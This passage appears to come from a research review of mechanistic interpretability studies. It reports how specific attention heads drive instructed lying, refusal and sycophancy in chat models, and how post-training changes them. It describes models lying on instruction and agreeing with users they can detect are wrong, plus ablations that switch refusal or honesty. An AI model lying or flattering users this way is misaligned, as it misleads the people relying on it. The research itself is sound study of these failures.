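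Patching also requires access to a model's internal activity. Anyone with enough hardware can patch Llama or Qwen, because their weights are public. A service that returns only text, or text with token probabilities, doesn't allow it. Only the developer's staff, and any outsiders they give access to the internals, can patch a closed model. Lieberum and colleagues carried out the Chinchilla study at Google DeepMind, and they thank coworkers there for accommodating the changes their experiments required. Google DeepMind has not released Chinchilla's weights, so outside researchers can't repeat the experiments on the same model.

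## Heads found for lying, refusal and sycophancy in chat models

Researchers have searched various chat models for the heads behind lying, refusal and sycophancy. Most searches cover models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, though two include models with 70 billion or more. Studies of the same behaviour often compare different kinds of prompt, which largely explains why they report different heads.

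### Lying on instruction in Llama-2-70B-chat

Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023), in *Localizing Lying in Llama*, studied how Llama-2-70B-chat behaves when a system prompt tells it to lie and the user asks whether a simple statement is true or false. They kept only statements that the much smaller Llama-2-7B-chat judged correctly with a probability above 85%, so a wrong answer from the large model was unlikely to reflect ignorance. Guessing would give about 50% accuracy, so a model that scores far lower must be using the correct answer to produce the wrong one.

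It was hard to get the model to lie in one word. When told to lie, it called true statements false straight away, but it tended to write filler such as "That's simple!" before calling false statements true. Judged by the next token alone, it therefore seemed to favour "False" nearly always. To fix this, the researchers started the reply with words such as "Oh that's an easy one! The statement is definitely". With such prefixes, accuracy fell below 5% under the best lying prompts and exceeded 95% under honest prompts. The same prompts worked poorly on the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions.

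Probes on individual heads suggested where the reversal happens. In the early and middle layers, some probes trained to recognise true statements under the honest prompt were still about 90% accurate under the lying prompt. After about layer 23, the accuracy of many probes fell as low as 10%, as would happen if true and false statements had swapped places along the probe's direction.

Patching pointed to the same part of the model. Campbell and colleagues copied head outputs from the honest run into the lying run, five layers at a time, over the last 25 token positions. Patching layers 19 to 23 raised accuracy from 2% to 63%. On 50 statements, they then patched all 320 heads in those layers except one, leaving out each head in turn. For most heads this made no difference, but leaving out any one of 46 lowered accuracy. Patching only those 46, which are 0.9% of the model's heads, gave 83%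 accuracy on scientific facts. This was better than patching all 320, possibly because some of the other heads make the honest answer less likely.

This search can miss heads that duplicate each other. It is also coarse, because changing one answer out of 50 was enough to put a head on the list. Results on other topics are a better test of the list. The last column shows how much of the gap between the lying and honest prompts the patch closes.

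| Topic | Honest prompt | Lying prompt | Lying prompt with 46 heads patched | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 96.2% | 4.4% | 83.0% | 86% |
| Cities | 83.9% | 4.5% | 68.8% | 81% |
| Companies | 98.4% | 3.1% | 72.1% | 72% |
| Animals | 89.9% | 5.1% | 63.5% | 69% |
| Chemical elements | 64.8% | 15.1% | 46.0% | 62% |
| Inventions | 81.1% | 19.7% | 40.2% | 33% |

The patch helps on every topic, but on chemical elements and inventions the model still gets most answers wrong. The wording of the prompt matters at least as much as the topic. With another lying prompt and another prefix, patching the same 46 heads brought accuracy to between 89% and 99% on all six topics. With a prompt that asked for answers "in an inaccurate manner", accuracy reached only 30% to 53%.

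Putting honest outputs into the lying run shows that the lies depend on what these 46 heads output. This is noising if lying is the behaviour under study. Campbell and colleagues also tried denoising, by putting the heads' outputs from a lying run into the honest run. Accuracy on scientific facts fell from 96% to 20% with outputs from the main lying prompt, but only to 71% with outputs from a prompt that asked for deceptive answers. The heads are therefore enough to produce most of the lying under one wording but not under another. The study did not compare them with random sets of 46 heads.

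The heads also act at many token positions. Patching them at the last position alone raised accuracy from 4.4% to 8.8%, while patching them at the last five raised it to 35% and at the last fifteen to 70%. Many of these tokens belong to the chat template or to the reply the researchers wrote.

### Twelve heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct

Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Lie?*, asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to lie about facts such as the capital of Australia, and projected the residual stream at each layer through the unembedding matrix. False answers such as "Sydney" and "Melbourne" appeared in the middle layers at the template tokens, before the model began its reply.

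To test whether the template tokens matter, they disabled parts of the computation there and scored how convincingly the model still lied. Zeroing MLPs at these tokens in roughly the first 15 layers often made the model tell the truth. Blocking attention from these tokens to the subject of the question disrupted lying most around layer 10, and blocking attention to words such as "lie" did so around layers 11 and 12. The result then reaches the final position around layer 13. The same interventions on truthful prompts did not produce this pattern, which is evidence that the model uses the template tokens differently when it lies.

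Huan and colleagues chose heads by zeroing them instead of patching them. They used questions that the model gets wrong less than 10% of the time when it answers normally and more than 90% of the time when told to lie. They then selected heads greedily by how much zeroing them reduced lying. With 12 of its 1,024 heads zeroed, a model told to lie gave wrong answers no more often than it does by mistake.

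The 12 heads are necessary for lying on these prompts, since lying stops without them, but this does not show what the heads do. Some of the attention that lying depends on goes to the instruction itself, and a model that no longer receives the instruction will answer truthfully even if every part that invents a falsehood is intact. The effect could also differ with another replacement value.

### Refusing harmless requests

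Refusal is easier to measure than lying because it usually shows in the first word of the reply. In an early experiment on Llama-2-7B-chat, researchers compared requests for instructions to make harmless things, such as a pie, with requests about dangerous ones. They measured the logit of "Sorry" minus the logit of "Sure". Patching the outputs of six heads from the dangerous request into the harmless one, at a single template token, pushed the model towards refusing. Doubling the patched contribution produced explicit refusals.

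The model still referred to the pie when it refused, so the patch had changed whether the model treated the request as harmful but not what the request was about. In preliminary tests with other prompt templates, four of the six heads appeared every time. However, the model kept refusing dangerous requests without the six heads, so they were not necessary for refusal. The experiment used 16 requests of each kind, all with the same wording, and covered one category of harm.

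Later work described refusal in terms of a direction in the residual stream instead of a list of heads. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025) credits Arditi and colleagues (2024) with showing that a single direction, which separates harmful from harmless prompts across layers, accounts for much of the tendency to refuse. This could explain why the six heads were sufficient but not necessary. If many heads and MLPs write along the same direction, a few of them can trigger refusal by writing strongly, and the others can still trigger it when those few are missing.

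*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) used a probe for refusal to score individual heads in models that reason in writing before they answer, and found that a small fraction of the heads work against refusal. Whether such a model refuses may therefore depend on the balance between heads that favour refusal and heads that oppose it, in which case a search for only the first kind would miss part of the mechanism.

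### A shared signal for error

There are more head-level studies of sycophancy than of refusal. One question in these studies is whether a model that agrees with a user's mistake has detected the mistake. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, argues that it has, based on twelve models from five developers, ranging from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters.

The sycophancy prompts state an answer and ask "Am I correct?" In one version the answer is right, and in the other it is wrong. A second set of prompts asks whether a statement is true or false, using different facts and with no user opinion. For each head, Pandey took the average output at the last prompt token under each version and measured how far apart the two averages were:

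score = length of (average output with wrong answers − average output with right answers)

Pandey ranked the heads separately for each of the two tasks and compared the top heads from each ranking. For a model with N heads, the comparison used the top √N, rounded up, so the two sets would share about one head by chance.

| Model | Heads in all | Heads on each list | Heads on both |
|---|---|---|---|
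| Gemma-2-2B | 208 | 15 | 13 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,024 | 32 | 21 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 1,600 | 40 | 16 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5,120 | 72 | 57 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 5,120 | 72 | 48 |

The score needs only ordinary runs, so it takes little compute, but it measures how much a head's output changes, not whether the change affects the answer. Pandey therefore patched every head in three models of up to 8 billion parameters. The score's correlation with the patching effects was 0.41 to 0.61, which makes it a rough guide. In rankings by patching effect, the two tasks shared 10 of their top 15 heads in Gemma-2-2B and 11 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but only 3 in Llama 3.1 8B. Three is still more than expected by chance, but the large overlaps in the table depend partly on the ranking method.

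Path patching gave stronger evidence in two models. In Gemma-2-2B, Pandey measured 275 connections, from one head to another or from a head to the output, and found that their effects in the two tasks correlated at 0.993. The correlations were similar in Phi-4. At 70 billion parameters, patching connections between heads took too much compute, so Pandey tested only direct effects on the output.

Pandey summarises these tests with a ratio, the average restoration from shared heads divided by the average from other heads. For Llama 3.3 70B it is 2,248 for sycophancy, 1,732 for judging statements and 6 for lying on instruction. The very large ratios are hard to interpret because they can arise when the other heads restore almost nothing, even if the shared heads restore only a modest amount.

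Setting the 13 shared heads in Gemma-2-2B to zero raised the rate of sycophantic agreement from 28% to 81% but barely changed accuracy on true-or-false statements, which went from 69% to 70%. This suggests that the heads help the model disagree with a mistaken user but aren't needed to classify a plain statement as true or false. The heads attend to much the same tokens whether the user is right or wrong, but copy different information from them, so earlier parts of the model must already have distinguished the right answer from the wrong one.

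### Sufficient but not necessary at 70 billion parameters

In the 70-billion-parameter models, patching and removing the shared heads gave different results. Pandey tested sufficiency by patching clean outputs into the heads, then tested necessity by replacing their outputs with averages. The numbers are shares of the difference between the clean and corrupted runs. A negative number in the last two columns means that removing the heads moved the result in the opposite direction from the one expected if the heads were necessary.

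| Model | Restored by shared heads | Restored by random heads | Lost without shared heads | Lost without random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 19.4% | 1.0% | 12.9% | 0.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 13.1% | 0.7% | −5.2% | 0.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.2% | −3.4% | −20.1% | −3.4% |

Pandey concludes that the shared heads are sufficient at 70 billion parameters but not uniquely necessary. "Sufficient" is too strong a word for heads that restore 13% of the difference. They clearly do more than random heads, but most of the difference must come from elsewhere.

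Pandey attributes the failed necessity test to redundancy, which is plausible given the self-repair in smaller models. The test also removes a smaller share of the heads as models grow, because each list has only √N heads. The shared heads are 6.3% of all heads in Gemma-2-2B but 1.1% in Llama 3.1 70B. This difference might explain why the test failed in larger models. Removing 6% of the heads in a 70-billion-parameter model, with random sets for comparison, would help separate the two explanations.

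The effect of ablating heads also depends on the replacement value. Setting the 51 shared heads in Llama 3.3 70B to zero, rather than to their averages, shifted the logit difference by 4.60, while zeroing other heads with equally large output weights shifted it by 0.17. Zeroing is too crude to establish that the shared heads are necessary, but the shift shows that the model can't compensate for every disruption to them.

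Pandey also removed a direction from the whole residual stream, one that separates prompts with wrong opinions from prompts with right ones. Sycophancy rose in both Llama models. The removal affects every component that writes along the direction, so the result is consistent with the shared heads being only some of its sources.

The larger model also seems to reach its answer differently. In Gemma-2-2B and Mistral 7B, the middle layers distinguished prompts where the model would correct the user from prompts where it would agree, and later layers weakened the distinction. Pandey reads this as the model detecting the error and then overriding it. In Llama 3.1 70B, the distinction grew steadily up to the last layer, with no visible point of override. The claim that a model detects the error and agrees anyway therefore has less support at this size.

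### After training against sycophancy

According to Pandey, Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B have the same base weights but different post-training. Llama 3.3 agrees with mistaken users far less often, but most of the same kind of overlap between heads remains. Pandey also found that removing the sycophancy direction had a larger effect on Llama 3.3, and concluded that the new training had hidden the mechanism while leaving it more accessible. The last three rows below are calculated from Pandey's rates.

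| | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy rate | 39% | 3.5% |
| Top heads shared by the two tasks | 57 of 72 | 51 of 72 |
| Increase after removing the direction | 10.5 points | 27 points |
| Resulting sycophancy rate | 49.5% | 30.5% |
| Increase as a share of the room left to rise | 17% | 28% |
| Factor by which the odds of agreeing rise | 1.5 | 12 |

The lower starting rate may account for part of the larger effect. A model at 3.5% has more room to rise than one at 39%. The larger effect is 2.6 times the smaller one, but only 1.6 times when each is divided by the room available. But moving from 3.5% to 30.5% is a much larger change in odds than moving from 39% to 49.5%, so room to rise can't be the whole explanation.

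The starting rate could also matter if removing the direction leaves a model less able to tell right opinions from wrong ones, so that it falls back on a habitual rate of saying yes. A model that normally corrects its users would then move further than one that already agrees with many of them, even if the direction plays the same role in both. Two rates from one pair of models aren't enough to distinguish this from a mechanism that has become stronger, so the comparison is better evidence that the signal persists than that it has grown.

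In a more controlled experiment, Pandey used DPO to train Mistral-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-2B to correct mistaken users and agree with correct ones. A control version of each model was trained on the same prompts with the preferred and rejected answers randomly shuffled. Training on the unshuffled answers cut the sycophancy rate from 28% to 2% in Mistral and from 52% to 28% in Gemma. A probe trained to detect wrong opinions still detected false statements almost as well as before. Its AUROC (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) fell from 0.844 to 0.836 in Mistral and from 0.674 to 0.648 in Gemma.

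A probe can thus still read the error signal after the behaviour has largely gone, though it can't show whether the model uses the signal in the same way. The training was also light, using 1,000 pairs of answers and changing only small additions to the query and value matrices, so it might have been too limited to change the model more deeply.

### Heads that carry the user's opinion

Pandey's two kinds of prompt both contain an opinion, so comparing them can't identify heads that transmit the opinion. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, compared prompts with and without an opinion in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B. They used four-choice science questions that a model answers correctly when the user gives no opinion but gets wrong when the user favours a particular wrong option.

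Because the opinion changes the model's answer, patching in this comparison will pick out every head involved in producing the answer, including heads that have nothing specifically to do with opinions. The researchers therefore added a run in which the answer changes only because two options have swapped letters.

| Run | User's opinion | Letter of the correct option | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
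| Plain | None | D | D |
| Opinion | B | D | B |
| Label-swapped | None | B | B |

They patched each head's output at the last position from the plain run into each of the other two runs. If patching a head restores "D" in both, that head is involved in retrieving an answer, whatever caused the answer to change. If patching it restores "D" only in the opinion run, the head is a candidate for carrying the opinion.

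The two groups are in different layers. In Llama, the heads that retrieve answers are in layer 17 and above, and their effects in the two experiments had a correlation of 0.85. The opinion begins to matter at the last position around layer 12, several layers before the model retrieves an answer. Heads in the earlier layers had effects mainly in the opinion run.

Replacing the outputs of the four strongest opinion heads with their plain values cut sycophancy in Llama from 100% to 13.5% of the test questions. The starting rate is 100% because Chen and colleagues kept only questions on which the opinion changes the answer. The opinion was spread across more heads in Mistral and Gemma, where patching ten heads left sycophancy at 19% and 23%. Zeroing a single opinion head in Llama also worked, raising accuracy under a misleading opinion by up to 44 percentage points and lowering accuracy on plain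 questions by at most 6.

These heads do more than copy a letter. Eight of the ten strongest in Llama were also among the top ten both when the questions had no answer letters and when the user described an option without using any of its words. To see what information the heads carry, the researchers moved their outputs from one question into an unrelated one. Outputs from answer-retrieval heads made the first question's wrong answer more likely in the second, while outputs from opinion heads had about a fifth as much effect. The opinion heads probably carry something like a pointer to the option the user prefers, which means little when the options are different.

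Chen and colleagues also found both groups in the base version of Llama, using prompts without a chat template. Seven of the top ten opinion heads and nine of the top ten retrieval heads were the same in both versions. The retrieval heads had almost identical effects in the two versions, while the strongest opinion heads in the chat model had more than twice their effect in the base model. Post-training here mostly strengthened heads that already responded to a stated answer.

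### Heads that persuasive text redirects

A user can also argue for a wrong answer instead of just stating it. In *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026) put a short persuasive passage before a four-choice question and patched heads from a neutral version of the prompt into the persuasive one. In Llama 3 8B, restoring a single head in layer 17 raised the probability of the right answer by 47 percentage points on average, while no other head raised it by more than 12. The strongest head raised it by 66 points in Gemma 3 12B, and by 36 points in both OLMo 2 7B and Qwen3 4B. These averages include only cases in which persuasion clearly changed the answer, which for Llama were 277 prompt pairs based on 64 questions.

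Sun and colleagues call these decision heads, although each copies whichever option it attends to and doesn't appear to compare the evidence for the options. Restoring the attention pattern of Llama's head, but not its values, recovered 42 of the 47 points, so the passage works mostly by changing where the head attends.

They then traced the cause to heads in earlier layers, which attend to keywords in the passage and alter the activations at the answer options. This makes the decision head attend to the favoured option. To test this route, they replaced the keywords with anonymous names and patched the earlier layers between the two versions. The answer changed much less when they held the decision head's attention fixed, as expected if the effect passes through that head.

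Llama's decision head is in the same layer where Chen and colleagues found that answer retrieval begins, though the two studies used different versions of Llama. Together, the studies suggest two ways that the same kind of head, which normally retrieves the right answer, can end up retrieving the wrong one. A stated opinion reaches the last position, which supplies the head's query, while a persuasive passage changes the answer options, which supply its keys. In either case, a study that looked only for the heads with the largest effect on the answer could mistake this head for the source of the error.

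### Why silencing heads can raise or lower sycophancy

Silencing the heads Pandey found in Gemma-2-2B makes the model more sycophantic, while silencing the heads Chen and colleagues found makes their models less sycophantic. These results are compatible if the two sets of heads have opposite functions. Pandey compares wrong opinions with right ones, which picks out heads that respond to error. Chen and colleagues compare an opinion with no opinion, which picks out heads that respond to what the user wants.

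Suppose a model agrees with the user when the signal from the user's opinion is stronger than the signal that the opinion is wrong. The numbers below are invented, and a positive total means the model agrees.

| | Opinion | Error signal | Total | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong error signal | +2 | −3 | −1 | Corrects the user |
| The same, with error heads silenced | +2 | 0 | +2 | Agrees |
| Weak error signal | +2 | −1 | +1 | Agrees |
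| The same, with opinion heads silenced | 0 | −1 | −1 | Corrects the user |

Chen and colleagues give much the same explanation, saying that Pandey's heads probably reflect truthfulness rather than opinion. Neither study silences both sets of heads in one model on the same prompts, which would test this directly.

In Pandey's experiment on Qwen3-8B, setting the shared heads to zero lowered sycophancy by 61 percentage points instead of raising it as expected. The rate couldn't rise because the model already agreed with every mistaken user, but that doesn't explain why it fell so far or why the logit difference moved in the opposite direction from Gemma's. Zeroing a head also removes any contribution it makes regardless of whether the user is right, and in Qwen that contribution may favour agreement. The model's accuracy on true-or-false statements stayed at 50% throughout, the same as guessing,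 so it isn't evidence that zeroing the heads leaves factual judgment intact.

Pandey also tested agreement on matters of taste, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, where there is no factual error to detect. The heads that ranked highly for factual errors tended to rank highly here too, but the direction they wrote was almost unrelated to the one for factual errors. Zeroing these heads had small effects, and the sign of the effect varied between models.

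### Doubt without an alternative answer

Users often challenge an answer without proposing another, for instance by asking "Are you sure?" Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) studied such pushback in Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*. They trained probes to detect whether the model abandoned or kept a correct answer, then steered the model along the directions the probes learned.

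In Gemma, steering a few heads in the middle layers worked better than steering the residual stream, even though the residual stream gave the most accurate probe, at 99.6%. Steering the heads raised accuracy after the user's challenge from 42.6% to 53.6%, while steering the residual stream raised it only to 46.9%. Steering heads in random directions had no effect. In Llama, steering heads raised accuracy from 37.2% to 49.3%, and a system prompt telling the model to stay truthful raised it almost as much, to 48.2%. The heads chosen for steering attended more than other heads to the user's expression of doubt.

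Genadi and colleagues found little overlap between their directions and known directions for truth, and concluded that resisting pressure and judging facts are related but distinct. Pandey attributes the small overlap to differences in prompt format. The behaviour itself could also be a reason. When Chen and colleagues replaced a stated opinion with bare doubt in Llama, only four of the ten strongest early heads remained in the top ten. Several of the new ones encoded the model's original, correct answer, apparently to suppress it. Bare doubt doesn't specify an answer option, so it makes sense that opinion heads would matter less.

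Other results suggest that sycophancy may not depend on one compact set of heads. *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers* selected 64 heads by path patching before retraining them, far more than the four that Chen and colleagues needed in Llama. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) compared three forms of sycophancy and found that they used largely the same heads, but removing together the highest-priority heads for one form disrupted less than 5% of their layer's effect. Noël, in *Belief Without Justification*, traces sycophancy in ten of eleven chat models to a single MLP weight matrix rather than to heads. This doesn't necessarily contradict the other findings, since an MLP could transform information that heads deliver, but a search restricted to heads would miss the MLP's role.

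### How much depends on short answers

The answer format limits some of these findings more than others. Sun and colleagues' decision heads are the most closely tied to multiple choice, because they select among options already in the prompt. When a model writes a free answer, there may be no such options, and Sun and colleagues say it is an open question whether the same mechanism operates there. There is stronger evidence that the opinion heads generalise, since most of them reappeared on questions without answer letters, although Chen and colleagues measured only the first token of the answer.

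A chat model forced to give a verdict also can't say that it is unsure, explain why the user is mistaken or reverse its answer halfway through a paragraph. Pandey's prompts ask for a judgment in a single turn. Sycophancy that builds up over a long conversation, or that consists of praising bad work, could depend on other heads.

A model that answers "False" because the system prompt tells it to is following an instruction, so the heads that matter for lying may be heads for following instructions. Campbell and colleagues call their own setting a toy scenario, and note that a realistic lie might aim to sell a product or change someone's political views. In an example from Huan and colleagues, zeroing 20 heads turns an invented biography of Jeff Bezos into an accurate one, so heads chosen on one-word answers can affect longer text, but the prompt asks for that lie too. They also study a simulated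 salesperson who has a reason to mislead customers but isn't told to, and there they control the model with steering directions instead of a list of heads.

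## What post-training changes in the heads

A base model and its chat version have the same layers and heads and differ only in their weights, so researchers can run both on the same prompt and copy part of the internal activity from one to the other. Ordinary patching instead copies activity between runs of a single model on different prompts. Because patching between models uses the same prompt for both runs, any effect comes from something that training changed.

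### Swapping parts between two checkpoints

A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved at some point in training. Moving activations from a later checkpoint into an earlier one resembles denoising and tests sufficiency, while the reverse resembles noising and tests necessity. The conclusion also depends on what the researcher moves.

| What moves | What a large effect shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
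| A head's output | That output carries part of the change | Whether training changed the head or something before it |
| Attention patterns | Part of the change is in where heads attend | Which earlier weights redirected them |
| Stored keys and values for the prompt | Part of the change is in how the model processes the prompt | Which heads or layers are responsible |
| Weights | Those weights carry part of the change by themselves | Changes that work only in combination with others |

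Suppose a head doubles its input in both the base model and the chat model, but post-training raises that input from 1 to 3. The head's output then rises from 2 to 6. Patching the chat model's output into the base model has a large effect, but copying the head's weights across has none, because post-training didn't change them.

A swap can also disturb a model simply because it mixes two networks that have come to differ. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) controls for this by also moving activity between checkpoints on an unaltered problem and measuring effects relative to that result. The paper found no sign of changes in how models represent the carried digit in arithmetic, though it used only 15 pairs of problems. Laubrock joined the lower layers of one checkpoint to the upper layers of another to study judgments of who wrote a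 text. The control was a judgment the models made well, but the authorship judgments were close to chance, where a small disturbance can change the result. Laubrock acknowledges that a fair control would also have been near chance.

### The same circuit after fine-tuning

In the best-known early study, *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) gave models a list of seven boxes and their contents, such as "The apple is in Box F", and asked what one box contained. Using path patching, they found 72 heads in Llama-7B that perform this task. Some heads find the right object's position in the list, others pass that position to the end of the prompt, and a last group uses it to fetch the object's name.

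The researchers then tested the same 72 heads in three models fine-tuned from Llama-7B, either by them or by other developers. They replaced the outputs of all other heads with averages. Guessing would give 14% accuracy, and random sets of heads gave at most 1%.

| Model | Further training | Accuracy of the full model | Accuracy with only the 72 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | None | 66% | 66% |
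| Vicuna-7B | Conversations with users | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, small additions to the weights | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% |

The original heads still account for most of the performance of the two models trained on arithmetic, but for less than half of the 16-point improvement from that training. When Prakash and colleagues repeated the search in these models, they found circuits of 175 heads that contained most of the original ones, and the added heads had the same roles.

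To find out which step had improved, Prakash and colleagues copied head outputs from the models fine-tuned on arithmetic into Llama-7B, using the same prompts. The outputs of the heads that fetch the name were enough to raise Llama-7B to the fine-tuned models' accuracy. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning enhances an existing mechanism instead of building a new one. The swap doesn't show that training improved the fetching heads, because they come last and their outputs include any improvement in earlier steps.

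Vicuna is the only chat model in this study, and chat training barely changed its accuracy, so the result is weak evidence about behaviours that chat training changes a lot.

### Eight heads behind several biases

In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) studied such a behaviour through several stages of post-training. They added a cue towards a wrong option to multiple-choice questions. The cue could be a user's suggestion, a false record of the model's earlier answer, an irrelevant fact about the wrong option, or a worked example that gave the same question the wrong label. They say a model caves when it answers correctly without the cue but picks the cued option with it.

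They began with ordinary patching inside each chat model, replacing a head's output at the last prompt token with its output on the uncued question. They ranked heads by how many answers returned to the correct option, then patched the top eight together on further questions. This reversed 92% of the changed answers in Llama-3.1-8B, 85% in Qwen2.5-7B and 69% in Gemma-2-9B, while random sets of eight reversed at most 8%. The Llama figure is slightly inflated because a fifth of its test cases had also been used to choose the heads. The effect was spread across more heads in Qwen2.5-14B, where patching eight reversed 44%. In the fifth model, Gemma-2-2B, they tested seven heads on suggested answers only, and patching them reversed 80%.

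The four biases share heads. In Llama and Gemma-2-9B, when the researchers left one type of cue out of the search, the heads they found still reversed 60% to 98% of the answers that the omitted type had changed.

The heads matter much less when a model answers in its own words. On open trivia questions, patching them reversed 15.6% of changed answers in Gemma-2-2B and 7.1% in Llama, where the best random set of heads reversed 5.4%. Patching had more effect when a user challenged a correct answer in a second turn. It reversed 75% of retractions in Gemma-2-2B and 44% in Llama, though the Llama result was below the 50% threshold the researchers had set.

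To test whether post-training had built cue-following into these heads, Gupta and colleagues copied the base model's query and output matrices for six of them into a fine-tuned model. The caving rate hardly changed, going from 80% to between 81% and 82% in Tulu-3-8B, a fine-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B, and from 100% to between 95% and 99% in Gemma-2-2B. The copied heads still read from the fine-tuned model's other layers, so their inputs may have contained information that would never have been present in the base model.

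A second experiment suggests that they did. Copying only the MLPs of the first two layers from the fine-tuned model into base Llama raised caving from 21% to 57%, and copying the first 12 layers in full raised it to 90%, even though the six heads are in layers 15 to 20. Copying these early layers also raised the share of uncued questions answered correctly from 3% to 72%, so part of their effect is to enable the model to answer in chat format.

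### Why comparisons in chat format mislead

A fair measure of caving uses only questions that both the base model and the instruction-tuned model answer correctly without the cue. Most base models answer few questions correctly inside a chat template, so the remaining sample is small and unusual, and the base model appears to cave on almost none of it. Both kinds of model can read plain text, and Gupta and colleagues ran the comparison both in plain text and with the chat template.

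| Model | Base, chat format | Chat version, chat format | Base, plain text | Chat version, plain text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0% | 62% | 70% | 62% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2% | 37% | 71% | 25% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0% | 48% | 75% | 58% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 19% | 77% | 33% | 43% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 46% | 14% | 51% | 19% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 20% | 15% | 25% | 8% |

In chat format, post-training appears to create caving in four of the six models. In plain text, two of those four cave clearly less after post-training, and Gemma-2-2B shows no significant change. Only OLMo-2 still caves more, and that increase is no longer significant when the researchers score the text the model writes instead of the logits of the option letters.

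A base model needs very little training to follow cues in chat format. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned base Llama on about 200 ordinary assistant replies, none containing a cue. On questions where Llama's chat version follows the cue, these models chose the cued option 86% to 94% of the time, compared with 80% for a model trained on 939,000 examples. Patching the eight heads reversed 54% to 73% of the changed answers, while patching random heads reversed at most 3%. Training on 200 code examples had nearly the same effect on how often the model followed the cue.

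These lightly trained models answered only about half of the questions without a cue correctly, while the fully trained model answered 73% correctly. But on questions that the researchers chose without regard to any model's answers, a cue raised the probability of the wrong option by about as much in the lightly trained models as in the fully trained one.

Even without further training, the base model chose the cued option 69% of the time when eight ordinary dialogue turns came before the question, up from 22% without them. The user and assistant markers seem to matter. On 41 test items that the base model answered correctly either way, it caved to the cue on 19 after turns with these markers and on none after the same text without them. The items come from only 11 questions, and the researchers had not planned this comparison in advance. Still, a model could start following cues in chat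 format simply because it has learned to answer in that format, even if nothing in its training data rewards agreement.

### The reinforcement-learning stage

Tulu 3 and OLMo 2 have public checkpoints from each stage of post-training. Gupta and colleagues measured susceptibility (how much a cue raises the probability of the wrong option) in the checkpoints after DPO and after reinforcement learning on checkable answers. Susceptibility was higher after reinforcement learning in 12 of 13 comparisons, by between 1 and 12 percentage points, and 11 of those increases were statistically significant.

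The exception was Tulu-3-70B, where nothing changed. Reinforcement learning altered that model's weights 45 times less than it altered the weights of the 8-billion-parameter version, so this is weak evidence about whether larger models resist the effect. Susceptibility also depends on the training recipe. Meta's own chat version of Llama-3.1-8B is about 15 points less susceptible than the final Tulu model built on the same base.

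To find the source of the rise, the researchers ran each checkpoint with the other's attention patterns in six middle layers, just below the lowest of the heads that attend to the cued letter. Everything else used the checkpoint's own weights. They scored each swap as

share moved = (susceptibility after the swap − own susceptibility) / (other checkpoint's susceptibility − own susceptibility)

If the two checkpoints' susceptibilities are 0.30 and 0.36, and a swap raises the lower one to 0.34, the share of the difference it moves is 0.04/0.06, or 67%. With suggested answers, the swap moved 72% to 73% of the difference in Tulu-3-8B and 61% to 62% in OLMo-2-7B, depending on the direction of the swap.

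The researchers decided in advance that the six layers had to move more than twice as much as any control set of layers. Tulu failed this test because random sets that included layer 17, which holds one of the main heads from the earlier search, moved 63% to 74%. The researchers then drew 20 new random sets for each pipeline, leaving out every layer with a head from the circuit, and none moved as much as 30%. This is reasonable evidence that the change lies in or near the circuit, but they decided to exclude layer 17 after seeing Tulu fail on the same questions.

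Swapping attention only in the layers that contain the letter-reading heads moved Tulu's susceptibility about 28% in the wrong direction. In OLMo, the same swap closed about half of the difference. So in Tulu, at least, reinforcement learning changed the computation leading up to these heads more than it changed how they attend.

Gupta and colleagues list 13 preset rules that their results did not meet. For example, one test scaled attention to the cue until the two checkpoints' heads attended to the cued letter equally often. This scaling was supposed to move at least 60% of the difference in all four cases, but in one it moved only 51%. Another rule required base models to become steadily more susceptible as attention to the cue increased in the middle layers, but OLMo's susceptibility fell at the strongest setting. The misses weaken the claims about particular layers and heads but have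 little effect on the claim that susceptibility rises. The rules come from a private log without outside timestamps.

### One head and the thinking mode

Reinforcement learning can also change what a model does with its template. Qwen3 models can reason in a thinking block before they answer, or the template can insert an empty thinking block so that they answer directly. In *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models on mathematics with the block left empty. The 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on 90 competition problems rose from 17% to 43%. The original model scored 74% when allowed to think.

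They suspected that training had partly switched the thinking mode back on. To measure this, they fed the original model identical text under both templates and took the average difference in its residual stream as a "think direction". They then measured how far training had moved the model along it:

shift = (change after training · think direction) / (think direction · think direction)

Training shifted the 8-billion-parameter model's middle layer by 0.56 along the direction, on a scale where 1 equals the shift produced by switching modes.

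Zhu and colleagues next copied one head's output at a time from the trained model into the original. A single head in layer 18 produced 44% of the trained model's shift, measured at layer 27, and the figure was the same on responses not used for ranking. This head places a quarter of its attention on the four tokens of the empty block. Preventing the 5% of heads that attend most to the empty block from attending to it moved the original model 78% of the way to its thinking mode, compared with 3% for random heads.

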